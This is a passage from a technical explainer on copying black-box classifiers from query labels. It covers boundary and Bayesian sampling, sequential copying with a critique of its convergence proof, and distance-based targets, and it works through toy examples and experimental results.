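A copier can also balance the queries and still minimise the original error by weighting each query by its class's share under P_Z divided by that class's share in the balanced set. In the toy example, positives make up 30% of the range and 50% of a balanced set, so each positive query gets a weight of 0.6 and each negative one a weight of 1.4. The copy learns from more examples of the smaller class without becoming biased towards predicting that class too often.

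None of this helps with a class that no query falls in. A copier that balances its set by discarding surplus negatives needs about 200 million uniform queries to collect 500,000 positives for the ten-dimensional ball, and about 20 trillion for the twenty-dimensional one.

### Using earlier answers to choose later queries

A copier can use the original's earlier answers to choose new queries near the decision boundary, where queries are most informative, instead of fixing the distribution in advance. Many active-learning methods choose the inputs for which a model's class probabilities are closest to even, but an original that returns only hard labels doesn't provide these probabilities.

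For a single boundary point, hard labels are enough. Suppose the copier of the toy classifier has learned that 0 is negative and 0.5 is positive. If the label changes only once between them, the boundary point lies somewhere in a gap of width 0.5. *Bisection* means querying the middle of the gap and keeping the half whose ends have different labels:

| Query | Label | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
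| 0.25 | negative | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | positive | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | positive | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | negative | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the gap, so nine queries reduce it to 0.5/2⁹, or just under 0.001. Another nine do the same for the upper end, starting from the gap between 0.5 and 1. Including the queries at 0, 0.5 and 1, the total is 21. A copy with its ends at the midpoints of the two remaining gaps disagrees with the original on less than 0.1% of the range. A copier that chose its queries uniformly at random would need about 1,000 to do as well on average.

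The reduction in queries depends on the label changing only once in each gap. If the original were also positive between 0.05 and 0.1, none of the 21 queries would land there and the copy would miss the region. The probability that at least one of 100 uniformly random queries would land there is above 99%. Practical methods therefore combine the search for the boundary with random exploration.

### Boundary sampling and fast Bayesian sampling

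*Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* proposes two methods that use only hard labels. Both choose all the queries before the copier trains any model, whereas Statuto and colleagues choose them while the copy trains.

*Boundary sampling* extends bisection to several attributes:

1. Draw uniform queries until two in a row have different labels.
2. Bisect the line between these two until a pair of points with different labels lies less than 0.01 apart.
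3. From one of them, take a step of length 0.05 in a random direction. If the label stays the same, try again from the same point in a direction turned a little further round, until a step crosses the boundary.
4. Repeat from the new point. The queries zigzag along the boundary in a trail called a thread, with each one within a step's length of the other side.
5. Start new threads from points along the way, on average after every five points. After a set number of threads, go back to step 1 to look for other parts of the boundary.

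Only half of the final set comes from this procedure. The other half consists of uniform queries, to cover the rest of the space.

*Fast Bayesian sampling* looks for the inputs about which the copier knows least. It treats the class labels as numbers and models them with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions under which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. Given some labelled queries, the process supplies a mean and a variance for every other input. The mean is a best guess at the label, and the variance measures how uncertain that guess is. The copier then favours inputs with a high value of

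variance × [ 1 + τ r² (1 − r)² ]

where r is the decimal part of the mean and τ is a constant, set to 10. With two classes coded 0 and 1, r is 0.5 where the process can't tell which class is right, so the bracket rewards queries near the suspected boundary.

The copier starts with ten uniform queries and fits the process to them. It then picks a random starting point, moves to the best input in its neighbourhood and queries it, refitting the process after each batch of such queries. An exact version would take time proportional to the cube of the number of queries. The fast version fits the process to at most 1,000 queries at a time and draws up to 50 new ones from each fit, so its time grows linearly with the total number of queries.

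In a two-dimensional illustration, the fast version spread its queries evenly, with little preference for the boundary. The paper attributes this to the shortcuts, since a version that refitted the process more often did concentrate its queries near the boundary. The formula also contributes. Because r²(1 − r)² is at most 1/16, the bracket is at most 1.625, and a point's distance from earlier queries can easily outweigh that.

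Coding classes as numbers causes a further problem when there are more than two classes. Between a region of class 1 and a region of class 3, the mean passes through 2. Its decimal part is zero there, so the bonus vanishes where the boundary is most likely to be.

### How the methods compared

Unceta, Palacios and colleagues compared both methods with uniform random sampling and an adapted form of Jacobian sampling, which Papernot and colleagues developed for attacking classifiers. *Jacobian sampling* trains a substitute model, finds the direction in which each attribute must change to alter the substitute's output, and moves existing queries in that direction. It uses only the sign of the change, so every attribute moves by the same amount and the queries form diagonal lines.

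The originals were neural networks, each with one hidden layer of five units, trained on six UCI data sets. For each original and each method, the copier generated up to a million queries and trained four kinds of copy: a network with the original's architecture, a deeper network, a decision tree and a logistic regression. The score was the balanced error on ten million reference points, drawn uniformly with the classes balanced. The printed formula for this score counts agreements, which would give a perfect copy a score of 1. The reported values are close to 0 for good copies, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

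Six data sets and four kinds of copy give 24 comparisons for each pair of methods, and each method had three rivals:

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 31 | 4 |
| Boundary | 31 | 29 | 12 |
| Fast Bayesian | 20 | 29 | 23 |
| Jacobian | 4 | 15 | 53 |

Random sampling did best on large query sets, but half of its wins came against Jacobian sampling, which lost to every other method. Against the two new methods, random sampling won 18 comparisons, tied 26 and lost 4, so the choice among these three often made no difference at this size.

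The test also favoured random sampling, because the reference points came from the same uniform distribution as that method's queries, apart from the balancing. Mozilla warns that such a test concentrates on the regions where the copy had most training. It is the right test for an owner who wants agreement across the whole cube, and a method that draws its queries elsewhere has to make up for the mismatch. The ranking could change if the owner cares about real cases, some of which fall outside the cube. The scaling puts about 99% of each attribute's values inside it, so with 60 unrelated attributes only 55% of cases would be inside on all of them. One of the six data sets has 60 attributes, but they are related because they are successive readings of one quantity.

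Fast Bayesian sampling improved fastest at the start and did comparatively well with few queries, so the paper calls it the most promising method, despite how much computation it needs. The case for it is weak if the original can be queried almost freely, as copying assumes. It was by far the slowest of the four methods and random sampling was the fastest, so a copier could use the same time to make many more random queries. Fast Bayesian sampling would be more useful where the original is slow to answer or the owner pays for each query.

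The best method also depended on H_C. Boundary sampling worked well for logistic regression, which has a single flat boundary, because points far from that boundary help little in placing it. Decision trees did best with random queries, because a tree needs at least one query in each region that gets its own leaf, and boundary sampling leaves large areas without any.

Neural network copies generally had the lowest errors, but on two data sets the network with the original's architecture did much worse than the deeper one. The choice of queries can't fully explain this. When Unceta, Palacios and colleagues fitted the original architecture directly to the ten million reference points for the liver data, its balanced error on those points was still 8%. That architecture can represent the original classifier exactly, so a perfect fit existed but training didn't find it.

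### When choosing queries adaptively saves little

Bisection can't start until the copier has queried a point on each side of the boundary. For the ball in twenty dimensions, finding the first positive takes about 40 million uniform queries on average. Boundary sampling begins with the same random search, so it would get stuck at its first step.

The copier can also need too many boundary points. If the boundary is flat and there are d attributes, d points on it are generally enough to fix its position. For the 166 attributes of the musk-1 data, that would take roughly 1,700 queries at about ten per bisection, provided the small errors in the points did not add up. A curved boundary needs points all over it. Placing them 0.05 apart over a surface that spans the cube takes about 20 points with two attributes, 400 with three and 500 billion with ten. A thread in boundary sampling covers only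 a small part of that surface.

Adaptive queries can mislead a copier whose H_C doesn't contain the original. Suppose the copier of the toy classifier trains a one-sided rule on the 21 bisection queries. Six of them lie below 0.3, nine in the positive region and six above 0.6. The table compares the three candidates:

| Copy | Error on the 21 queries | Error under uniform queries |
|---|---|---|
| "x at most 0.6" | 29% | 30% |
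| "x at least 0.3" | 29% | 40% |
| Always negative | 43% | 30% |

On the bisection queries, "at least 0.3" ties for the best copy and "always negative" looks the worst, but under uniform queries the two swap places. Bisection queries cluster around the two boundary points, so the number of queries in each region gives almost no indication of its width. The copier can avoid this problem by choosing among the candidates on a fresh uniform sample, or by weighting each query by the length of the range it represents. The problem doesn't arise when the original is in H_C.

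### Images and text

Photographs occupy a minute part of the space of possible images. An image with independently drawn pixels looks like static, and a copier could send a million of them without producing anything recognisable. The original still labels each one, and the copy may learn to reproduce those labels faithfully. But c in the bound at the start is then so large that a low error on static does not guarantee a low error on photographs.

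Searching for the boundary doesn't solve this. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog is a blend of the two, so bisection finds where the original classifier's prediction changes on blended images. Bisection is even less suited to text, because two sentences have no midpoint. All the sampling methods above assume that attributes are real numbers.

Unceta and colleagues accept this as a limitation of copying. They describe images and text as lying on a *manifold*, a lower-dimensional surface within the full space, and argue that the copier has to draw queries from that surface. One way is to train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the example from them. The copier can then vary these numbers and send the reconstructed images to the original. But training an autoencoder takes real examples, and the setting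 assumes that the original's training data are lost. The copier could use other images of the same kind, but the queries would then miss whatever that collection leaves out.

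## Can the queries and the copy be chosen together?

In single-pass copying, the copier draws every query before training the copy, so the copy's mistakes can't guide the choice of queries. Unceta and colleagues saw this as a simplification and left the joint choice of queries and copy to later research, partly because it needs a copy that can keep learning as new labels arrive. Statuto and colleagues took up the problem in a February 2023 preprint, published later that year in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Their sequential method alternates between looking for queries on which the current copy does badly and retraining the copy on them. It needs far less memory than a single pass, but the preprint's convergence proof fails, and the repaired proof covers only a simpler algorithm than the one they tested.

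### From a minimum over queries to a maximum

In their account of the single-pass copy, Unceta and colleagues define the best set of queries as the one with the lowest empirical fidelity error, a definition that favours queries on which the copy's mistakes don't show. Statuto and colleagues reverse it. If θ_{t−1} stands for the copy's parameters after the previous round, round t consists of two steps:

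S_t = arg max over S of R_emp(θ_{t−1}), measured on S

θ_t = the θ with the lowest capacity Ω(θ) whose error on S_t is within ε of the lowest possible

Taking the maximum over the queries makes sense because a query on which the copy and the original disagree shows where the copy needs correcting. Suppose the current copy of the toy classifier is positive on [0.27, 0.63]. The maximum places every query between 0.27 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.63, where the copy is wrong.

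Taken literally, however, the two steps can cycle between the same two copies. The original labels all of those queries negative, so the simplest copy that fits them is "always negative". That copy errs only between 0.3 and 0.6, where every label is positive, so the next copy is "always positive". This one errs only outside that interval, where every label is negative, so retraining on its errors brings back "always negative". The copier avoids this loop by keeping the queries from earlier rounds.

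The maximum error also doesn't measure a copy's quality. With the 0/1 loss, the copier can place all N queries where the copy and the original classifier disagree, so every imperfect copy has a maximum error of 1, whether it is wrong on 6% of inputs or 60%.

The copier also cannot compute the maximum, because it can find disagreements only by sending queries. These become harder to find as the copy improves. A batch of 100 random queries contains no disagreement 37% of the time if the copy is wrong on 1% of inputs, and 90% of the time if it is wrong on 0.1%.

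### The working algorithm

Statuto and colleagues replace the maximum with random queries and a filter:

1. Draw n random inputs from the query distribution, record the original's labels, and train a first copy.
2. Draw n more, label them, and add them to the stored set.
3. For every stored query, measure the distance ρ between the current copy's output and the label.
4. Discard the queries whose ρ is below a threshold δ.
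5. Halve the penalty weight λ if the stored set is at least as large as in the previous round. Otherwise multiply λ by 1.5.
6. Retrain the copy, starting from its current parameters, with a penalty of λ times the distance the parameters move.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a set number of rounds.

The original still returns only a class, but the copy now has to return a probability for each class. The algorithm turns the label into a list with a 1 for the returned class and a 0 for every other class, and compares the two lists:

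ρ(z, θ) = ‖f_C(z, θ) − f_O(z)‖ / √k

Here k is the number of classes and the double bars denote straight-line distance. With two classes, ρ is the probability that the copy gives to the wrong class. The training loss is the average of ρ² over the stored set.

To see what the filter does, give the interval copy [0.27, 0.63] slightly blurred ends, so that its probability of "positive" rises and falls along S-shaped curves of width 0.01. It then treats five queries as follows:

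| Query | Label | ρ | Kept if δ = 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | negative | 0.00000004 | no |
| 0.28 | negative | 0.73 | yes |
| 0.45 | positive | 0.00000003 | no |
| 0.58 | positive | 0.007 | yes |
| 0.85 | negative | 0.0000000003 | no |

The copy labels 0.58 correctly and with more than 99% confidence, yet the query stays. The threshold of 0.0005 is the largest that Statuto and colleagues used in their main experiment. At their smallest, 10⁻¹⁰, all five queries would stay. So the filter doesn't pick out the copy's worst errors, as the maximum would. It removes only what the copy has already learned almost perfectly. (The preprint's prose describes keeping the queries with ρ below the threshold, but its pseudocode keeps those above, which is clearly the intention.)

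Statuto and colleagues call ρ a measure of uncertainty, and assume that all of it comes from the copy's parameters, since the labels contain no noise. "Error" would be a better name, because ρ depends on the label and is largest when the copy is confidently wrong. The assumption fails when H_C lacks the original. In the earlier example with one-sided rules and only 15% of queries below 0.3, the closest copy, "at most 0.6", has a fidelity error of 0.15. Once that copy is confident, the filter discards every query it classifies correctly and leaves only those below 0.3, all labelled negative. Retraining on them can produce "always negative", which doubles the error to 0.30.

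The search for the simplest adequate copy happens in step 6. The copier starts with a low capacity and a loose tolerance, then raises the capacity and tightens the tolerance until the error is below ε. As printed, the rule sets each new tolerance to the smaller of ε and half the old tolerance, so the tolerance drops straight to ε. Taking the larger of the two gives the gradual schedule described in the text. For neural networks, Statuto and colleagues control capacity by stopping training early. However, their main experiment uses one network size and 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the stored set, in every round, so it involves little search for a simpler copy.

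### Forgetting

Discarding a query removes the only constraint that kept the copy correct at that point. In the table, only 0.28 (negative) and 0.58 (positive) remain after filtering. The interval [0.43, 1] fits both, but it disagrees with the original on 53% of the range, compared with 6% for the copy before retraining. The stored set no longer contains any evidence that inputs above 0.6 are negative. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a common problem for networks that learn from a stream of data.

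Statuto and colleagues demonstrate it on data in which two classes form interlocking spirals. The original is a support vector machine with perfect accuracy, and the copy is a neural network that receives 100 new queries a round for 30 rounds. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and no penalty, the stored set levelled off at about 250 queries and the copy was still reasonably accurate. With thresholds of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, the copy did worse than a network that trained once on each batch of 100 and then discarded it.

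The penalty changes the quantity that retraining minimises to

average of ρ² over the stored set + λ‖θ − θ_{t−1}‖

In the toy example, this favours the interval closest to the old one among those that fit both stored labels. Moving the lower end from 0.27 to just above 0.28 is enough, and the resulting copy is wrong on about 5% of the range instead of 53%.

This works because small parameter moves preserve what the copy has learned, even where no stored query remains. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance m changes ρ by at most L × m at any input. A query that the filter discarded had ρ below δ, so after the move its ρ is still below δ + L × m. This protection weakens over successive rounds because the moves add up.

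Too large a λ stops the copy from learning. The printed penalty is the distance, not its square, so the parameters don't move unless the slope of the average loss is steeper than λ. If they don't move, the copy fails to learn new queries, the filter can't discard them, and the stored set grows. On the spirals, the set kept growing when λ was large and stayed roughly constant when λ was 0.05 or 0.1.

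Step 5 uses this pile-up to adjust λ. A growing set suggests that the penalty is blocking learning, so the algorithm halves λ. A shrinking set suggests that the copy already handles most queries, so the algorithm raises λ to keep the set's size steady. If λ starts at 0.5, ten consecutive rounds of growth reduce it to about 0.0005. With this rule and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the spiral copy reached an accuracy above 0.95 with about 200 stored queries.

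### The convergence proof

The preprint contains two theorems meant to show that sequential copies approach the single-pass copy. Let S be an infinite list of queries and let S_1, S_2, … be finite sets that grow towards it, each containing the one before. Every copy gets a total score, which adds up one probability per query:

F_t(θ) = Σ P(θ | f_C(z, θ), f_O(z)), summed over the queries z in S_t

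F(θ) is the same sum over all of S. Theorem 1 states that F_t converges uniformly to F, meaning the largest gap between them over all θ shrinks to zero. Theorem 2 states that the θ that maximises F_t therefore converges to the θ that maximises F.

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on one bound. Each missing term lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most the number of missing terms:

largest gap between F and F_t ≤ number of queries in S but not in S_t

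Statuto and colleagues wrongly conclude that this number goes to zero because S_t approaches S. After 30 rounds of 100 queries, S_t contains 3,000 queries and infinitely many are still missing. Infinitely many will be missing after any number of rounds, so the bound is always infinite.

A better bound wouldn't fix the theorem, because F itself is usually infinite. With the exponential form and γ equal to 1, each query in the toy example contributes 1 when copy and original agree and 0.37 when they disagree. A perfect copy scores 1 per query, and "always negative" scores about 0.81 on average. Over infinitely many queries both totals are infinite, so no copy has the highest F, and the sequence in Theorem 2 has no optimum to converge to. The theorem holds if S is finite, but then it only means that a copier who eventually uses all the queries ends up with the single-pass copy.

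The bound on a single term can also fail for continuous parameters, because P(θ | …) is then a probability density, which can exceed 1.

### Repairing it with averages

Dividing by the number of queries solves the problem, because the average converges as queries are added, while the total grows without limit. It doesn't change which copy does best in a given round, since every copy's total shrinks by the same factor. For "always negative" under uniform queries, the number of disagreements after N queries is about 0.3N, give or take 14 for a thousand queries and 145 for a hundred thousand. The share of disagreements is about 0.3, give or take 0.014 for a thousand queries and 0.0014 for a hundred thousand.

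Let R_N(θ) be the average loss on N queries and R(θ) the fidelity error. A *uniform law of large numbers* states that the largest gap between them over all θ, written Δ_N, goes to zero with probability 1. A standard version requires four conditions:

- The copier draws the queries independently from one fixed distribution P_Z.
- The set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded.
- For each input, the loss is a continuous function of θ.
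- The loss never exceeds some function of the input that has a finite average.

A neural network with bounded weights meets the last three conditions when the loss is ρ², which is continuous in the weights and at most 1. The 0/1 loss isn't continuous, but a finite VC dimension can replace both continuity and the bound on the parameters.

The rest is short. Let θ_N minimise R_N and let θ* minimise R. Then

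R(θ_N) ≤ R_N(θ_N) + Δ_N ≤ R_N(θ*) + Δ_N ≤ R(θ*) + 2Δ_N

Each outer inequality replaces one kind of error with the other, which adds at most Δ_N, and the middle one holds because θ_N has the lowest average loss. As Δ_N goes to zero, the fidelity error of the trained copy approaches the lowest in the family.

This result concerns errors, whereas Theorem 2 concerned parameters. For the parameters to converge too, the best θ must be unique. Statuto and colleagues make this assumption and call it common, but it generally fails for the networks in their experiments, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the copy. An owner loses little if only the error converges.

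The repaired theorem covers ordinary empirical risk minimisation on a growing sample, where the copier adds random queries each round, keeps them all, and finds the best copy every time. It doesn't cover the filter, because once the filter discards queries, the stored ones are no longer an independent sample from P_Z. Statuto and colleagues acknowledge that discarding queries breaks the assumptions of their theorems, and present the penalty as a way to restore convergence. They argue that if the parameters converge, the distance between their values in successive rounds must go to zero, so the penalty forces that distance to be small.

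This reverses the implication, since the distance between rounds can shrink to zero without the copy approaching the best one. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to zero, but their total length is unlimited. With a very large λ, the copy never moves, so the distance between rounds is zero and the copy stays as bad as it was after the first 100 queries. The penalty is a sensible defence against forgetting, but it doesn't guarantee that the copy converges to the best one. A copier who wants that guarantee can save the discarded queries to disk and train on all of them at the end, which amounts to a single-pass copy.

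### Fifty-eight data sets

Statuto and colleagues tested the full algorithm on 58 UCI data sets, using the same six types of original as the earlier study of 60 data sets. Every copy was a neural network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 10 units. The copier drew 100 new queries from a normal distribution in each of 30 rounds, and they ran each experiment 30 times. They tried eleven thresholds for every data set and reported several settings, including the most accurate one and the one that stored the fewest queries. The last column below shows the average size of the stored set as a share of the 3,000 queries in a single pass, calculated from their efficiency scores.

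| | Mean accuracy on real test data | Average stored set |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.839 | – |
| Single-pass copies | 0.800 | 100% |
| Sequential copies, most accurate setting | 0.794 | 14% |
| Sequential copies, smallest stored set | 0.776 | 6% |

At the most accurate setting, the sequential copy matched the single-pass copy on 53 data sets, did worse on four and better on one. So a copier can discard most queries along the way and lose little accuracy on average.

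The 14% refers to memory. The method saves no labels, because the copier still sends 100 new queries to the original in every round, about 3,000 in all. The memory saved was tiny in absolute terms, since 3,000 queries take up about 4 megabytes even for the widest data set in the study, which has 166 attributes. The saving would matter for the million-query sets of the earlier experiments, but this study didn't test the method at that scale.

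The abstract's claim that the method also saves training time is less certain. The copy trains 30 times on an average of about 430 queries (14% of 3,000). If both methods use 1,000 epochs per training run, the sequential copy processes about four times as many examples as the single-pass copy, so it saves training time only if the copier stops early. Statuto and colleagues estimate that accuracy levels off after 11.5% of the rounds, between the third and the fourth, and stopping there would take at most a third of the single-pass work. But their formula assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line from zero. A copy of a two-class original starts at around one half, which would move the estimate closer to round seven, when most of the saving could be gone.

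How much the filter can discard depends on the original. On the abalone data, the most accurate setting discarded almost nothing, but on the planning data it stored only about nine queries on average. Unceta and colleagues had found an original for the planning data that gives every input the same class, and a constant rule takes very few examples to learn.

Matching the single-pass copy is a modest standard, because on 19 data sets neither kind of copy reproduced the original's accuracy. On molec-biol-splice, a collection of DNA sequences, the original was right 94% of the time, the single-pass copy 59% and the sequential copy 58%. Statuto and colleagues suggest that such copies lacked capacity or that the queries fell in the wrong region. 3,000 queries may also be too few for 60 attributes. These figures are all accuracies, and the results for the 58 data sets don't include fidelity errors.

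The choice of settings favours the sequential copies. For each data set, Statuto and colleagues picked the most accurate threshold using the original's real test data, then reported its accuracy on the same data. Picking the best of eleven noisy results tends to overstate its accuracy, and the single-pass copy wasn't selected this way. They note that this requires access to the test data and consider the assumption reasonable, but copying is meant for cases where the data are lost. A copier could instead choose the threshold by measuring fidelity on fresh queries, which would need some extra labels. This might give a different threshold, because queries drawn from a normal distribution don't resemble real cases.

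## Can a copy learn from more than class labels?

The single-pass and sequential copies so far learned only from hard labels, which don't show how far an input is from the decision boundary. A copier can estimate that distance by sending more queries, and in January 2026 Jiménez and Pujol proposed training the copy on it. *Distance-based copying of machine learning classifiers* (Jiménez Lumbreras, 2026), a master's thesis, presents the same method. These copies were often more accurate than copies trained on labels, but on real data they were usually less faithful to the original classifier.

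### What a hard label leaves out

Suppose the toy classifier computes a probability of "positive" that rises along an S-shaped curve as x moves into the region from 0.3 to 0.6. The table shows a steep curve and one ten times more gradual. It also shows the *signed distance*, the distance to the nearest boundary point, with a plus sign for positive inputs and a minus sign for negative ones.

| Input | Hard label | Probability, steep curve | Probability, gradual curve | Signed distance |
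|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | negative | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 0.31 | positive | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.45 | positive | 0.999 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

The inputs 0.31 and 0.45 have the same label, although a tiny change would flip only the first. The label changes abruptly between 0.29 and 0.31, and labels on either side don't indicate how close the decision boundary is. The signed distance to the boundary passes smoothly through zero there, and a single value can determine many labels. For example, a distance of 0.15 at 0.45 means that every input from 0.3 to 0.6 is positive.

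The two probability curves give identical labels, so a copier couldn't work out from any number of labels which curve the classifier uses. However, anyone who knew the label of every input could calculate the signed distances. These distances therefore contain no information about the original beyond its labels, but each one summarises the labels around an input in one number.

A copier can learn more from class probabilities than from labels alone. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a network memorised a set of input–label pairs, and students then trained on its class probabilities, or *soft labels*, for some of them. The students got about 50% of the remaining pairs right, compared with about 30% for a network trained independently. Some interfaces that return only an answer still let a user find the hidden scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers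 from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites a case in which users of a language model can add a bonus to a chosen output's score and find the original score by bisection, though an ordinary hard-label classifier doesn't offer this control.

### Signed distances as targets

Jiménez and Pujol code the classes as −1 and +1 and replace the label with the target

l_α(x) = f_O(x) × d(x)^α

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. If α is 0, the target is the label itself, and if α is 1, it is the signed distance. At 0.31 the target is 1 for α = 0, 0.1 for α = 0.5 and 0.01 for α = 1. The copy becomes a regression model, which predicts a number, and the sign of that number gives its label.

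They prove that the targets of nearby inputs are close together. If D is the largest possible distance between two inputs, then

|l_α(x) − l_α(y)| ≤ 2‖x − y‖^α, for α above 0 and up to 1

|l_α(x) − l_α(y)| ≤ 2αD^(α−1) ‖x − y‖, for α of 1 or more

If two inputs x and y have different labels, neither can be further from the boundary than from the other input. Each target is therefore at most ‖x − y‖^α in absolute value, and the two targets differ by at most 2‖x − y‖^α. If x and y have the same label, their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖, by the triangle inequality.

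For α = 1, the factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. If an attribute takes only whole numbers and the label changes between 3 and 4, the signed distances there are −1 and +1, which differ by 2 although the inputs differ by 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a factor of 1 for any bounded, connected region, but its proof uses the straight line between the two inputs, which may leave the region. In a horseshoe whose two tips have different labels and almost touch, the factor is still 2. The smaller factor holds in a box, the usual region for copying.

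The theorem describes only the targets that the copy is trained to fit. For any α above 0, a copy that fits the targets perfectly has exactly the original's boundary, however jagged. Jiménez and Pujol describe α as controlling regularisation, and their copies' boundaries did become smoother as α increased. This smoothing is possible only because the copies fit the targets imperfectly.

### Estimating distances from labels alone

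Jiménez and Pujol give two algorithms. The individual algorithm estimates one distance at a time:

1. Query an input z.
2. Query m random points in a large ball around z, and find the one closest to z that has a different label.
3. Query m points in a small ball around that point, and look for one with a different label from z that is even closer to z.
4. Repeat step 3 a set number of times. The distance from z to the last point found is the estimate.

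If step 2 finds no different label, the copier stores the ball's radius as the distance. (Read literally, the published pseudocode measures closeness from the centre of the small ball in step 3, which would make the search hop back and forth across the boundary.)

The grouped algorithm shares queries between inputs. The copier picks a centre, queries points in a small inner ball and a larger outer ball around it, and assigns each inner point its distance to the nearest queried outer point with a different label. Suppose the centre is 0.35 and the outer points are 0.17, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.52. The inner point 0.32 is positive and the nearest negative outer point is 0.28, so its estimated distance is 0.04, while the true distance is 0.02. If the search finds a point with a different label, the estimate can't be smaller than the true distance, which is the distance to the closest such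 point, queried or not. The sign of the estimate is always right, because the copier also queried the inner point.

The overestimates grow with the number of attributes. If the boundary is flat and there are 166 attributes, the number in the musk-1 data, the closest crossing found along 1,000 random directions is typically about four times as far away as the boundary's nearest point.

The individual algorithm needs far more queries per distance than the grouped one. It sends up to 301 with 100 points per ball and three rounds of search, while the grouped algorithm sends two with 100 points in each of its two balls. A million queries would then produce about 3,300 distances from the individual algorithm or 500,000 from the grouped one, though the grouped distances are clustered, so they cover the space less evenly.

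### Does a low distance error mean a low fidelity error?

Changing the targets changes the risk that training minimises. If g(z, θ) is the number the copy predicts, the risk with the usual squared loss is

R_α(θ) = E[ (g(z, θ) − l_α(z))² ], with z drawn from P_Z

With α = 1, we call this the *distance error*. It can rank copies differently from the fidelity error. A copy of the toy classifier that outputs three times the signed distance gets every label right, but its distance error under uniform queries is 0.13. A copy that outputs the signed distance plus 0.01 has a distance error of 0.0001, but mislabels 2% of inputs because it is positive on [0.29, 0.61].

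A low distance error does guarantee a low fidelity error if few queries fall near the boundary. The copy can mislabel a point at distance s from the boundary only if its output there is off by at least s. So if its output is never off by more than ε, all its mistakes lie within ε of the boundary. In the toy example, that strip is a fraction 4ε of the range, so if the output is never off by more than 0.01, the fidelity error is at most 4%.

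Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, prove the general version for classifiers that estimate a class probability and compare it with one half. Their argument carries over to distances. If, for every t, at most a share C × t^a of queries lies within t of the boundary, then

fidelity error ≤ C × ε^a

In the toy example, C is 4 and a is 1. The bounds are tighter for a loss that gives less weight to a mistake when the true probability is close to one half. This loss suits learning from noisy labels, where the label in such cases is almost random, but in copying every disagreement with the original classifier counts in full.

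Training controls the average squared error rather than the largest error, which gives a weaker guarantee. A copy that mislabels a share δ of inputs has the smallest squared error when those inputs are the ones nearest the boundary. Even then, its distance error in the toy example is at least δ³/48. A distance error of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, could therefore accompany a fidelity error of almost 17%.

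The guarantee becomes useless when most inputs are near a boundary. Suppose an original on [0, 1] switches class every 0.001. No input is more than 0.0005 from the nearest boundary, so a copy that always outputs a tiny positive number has a typical error of only 0.0003, yet it mislabels half the inputs. Boundary sampling causes the same problem even with a simple original, because it places many queries where a wrong label hardly affects the distance error.

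This explains how distance copying can smooth the original. Suppose the toy classifier is also positive between 0.9 and 0.902. Missing this region adds 0.2 percentage points to a copy's fidelity error. But if the copy outputs a number just below zero there and is right everywhere else, its distance error is less than a billionth, so correcting the labels would barely reduce the error that training minimises. The region still affects the targets around it, since the signed distance at 0.85 changes from −0.25 to −0.05. The copy may therefore learn that a boundary is close without returning "positive" inside the region. If such regions are mistakes that the original picked up from noisy data, missing them makes the copy more accurate but less faithful to the original.

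Training on distances also doesn't fix a copy hypothesis space that is too small. In the earlier example with 15% of queries below 0.3, a straight-line score fitted to the labels has a fidelity error of 0.44, although a one-sided rule could achieve 0.15. Fitting the line to signed distances instead lowers the error only to 0.42.

### What the experiments found

Jiménez and Pujol used three synthetic data sets with two attributes and three UCI data sets with more than two. The originals were random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. The copies were small, medium and large neural networks, and gradient-boosted trees.

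With α set to 1, copies from the grouped algorithm generally had lower fidelity errors than label copies when the number of training points was small or moderate, but this advantage mostly disappeared at the largest size. For neural network copies, distance copying gave a lower final fidelity error than label copying in 17 of 18 cases on two of the synthetic data sets and in two of nine on the third. On the UCI data, label copying gave the lower error in all 27 cases.

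Some of the differences were large. On one synthetic data set, a large network copying gradient-boosted trees had a fidelity error of 3.6% with distances and 4.7% with labels. On one UCI data set, a medium network copying the same type of original had errors of 15.0% with distances and 8.7% with labels. The individual algorithm usually had a higher error than both, and in these two cases its errors were 13.3% and 24.0%.

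The next comparison used a million synthetic points and the grouped algorithm. The table gives the average change in error relative to label copying, so a negative number means that using distances reduced the error.

| Copy | Classification error, α = 1 | Fidelity error, α = 1 | Classification error, best α | Fidelity error, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −7.5% | +3.8% | −12.4% | −4.2% |
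| Medium network | −7.0% | +7.7% | −15.1% | −1.6% |
| Large network | −16.6% | +6.0% | −19.9% | −4.1% |
| Boosted trees | +0.9% | +59.8% | −5.2% | +14.2% |

With α = 1, the networks became more accurate but less faithful, as we would expect if the method smooths away some of the original's mistakes. A few extreme cases inflate the average gain in accuracy. For the large network, classification error fell by a median of only 5.3%, but in one case it fell by 100%, which can happen when a label copy makes only one or two mistakes. The boosted trees lost a lot of fidelity, probably because their output is made of steps and fits a smooth slope poorly.

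The results for the best α are less convincing because picking it favours distance copying, just as picking the best threshold favoured sequential copies. Fresh queries are enough to choose α for fidelity, but choosing it for accuracy requires real cases with correct labels, which the copier may not have. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves a similar limit for a related method that averages a model's predictions with those of a student trained on them. With the best weights, the average can beat both models. Unlabelled inputs and the model's predictions are not enough to find those weights, but a small set of correctly labelled cases is enough.

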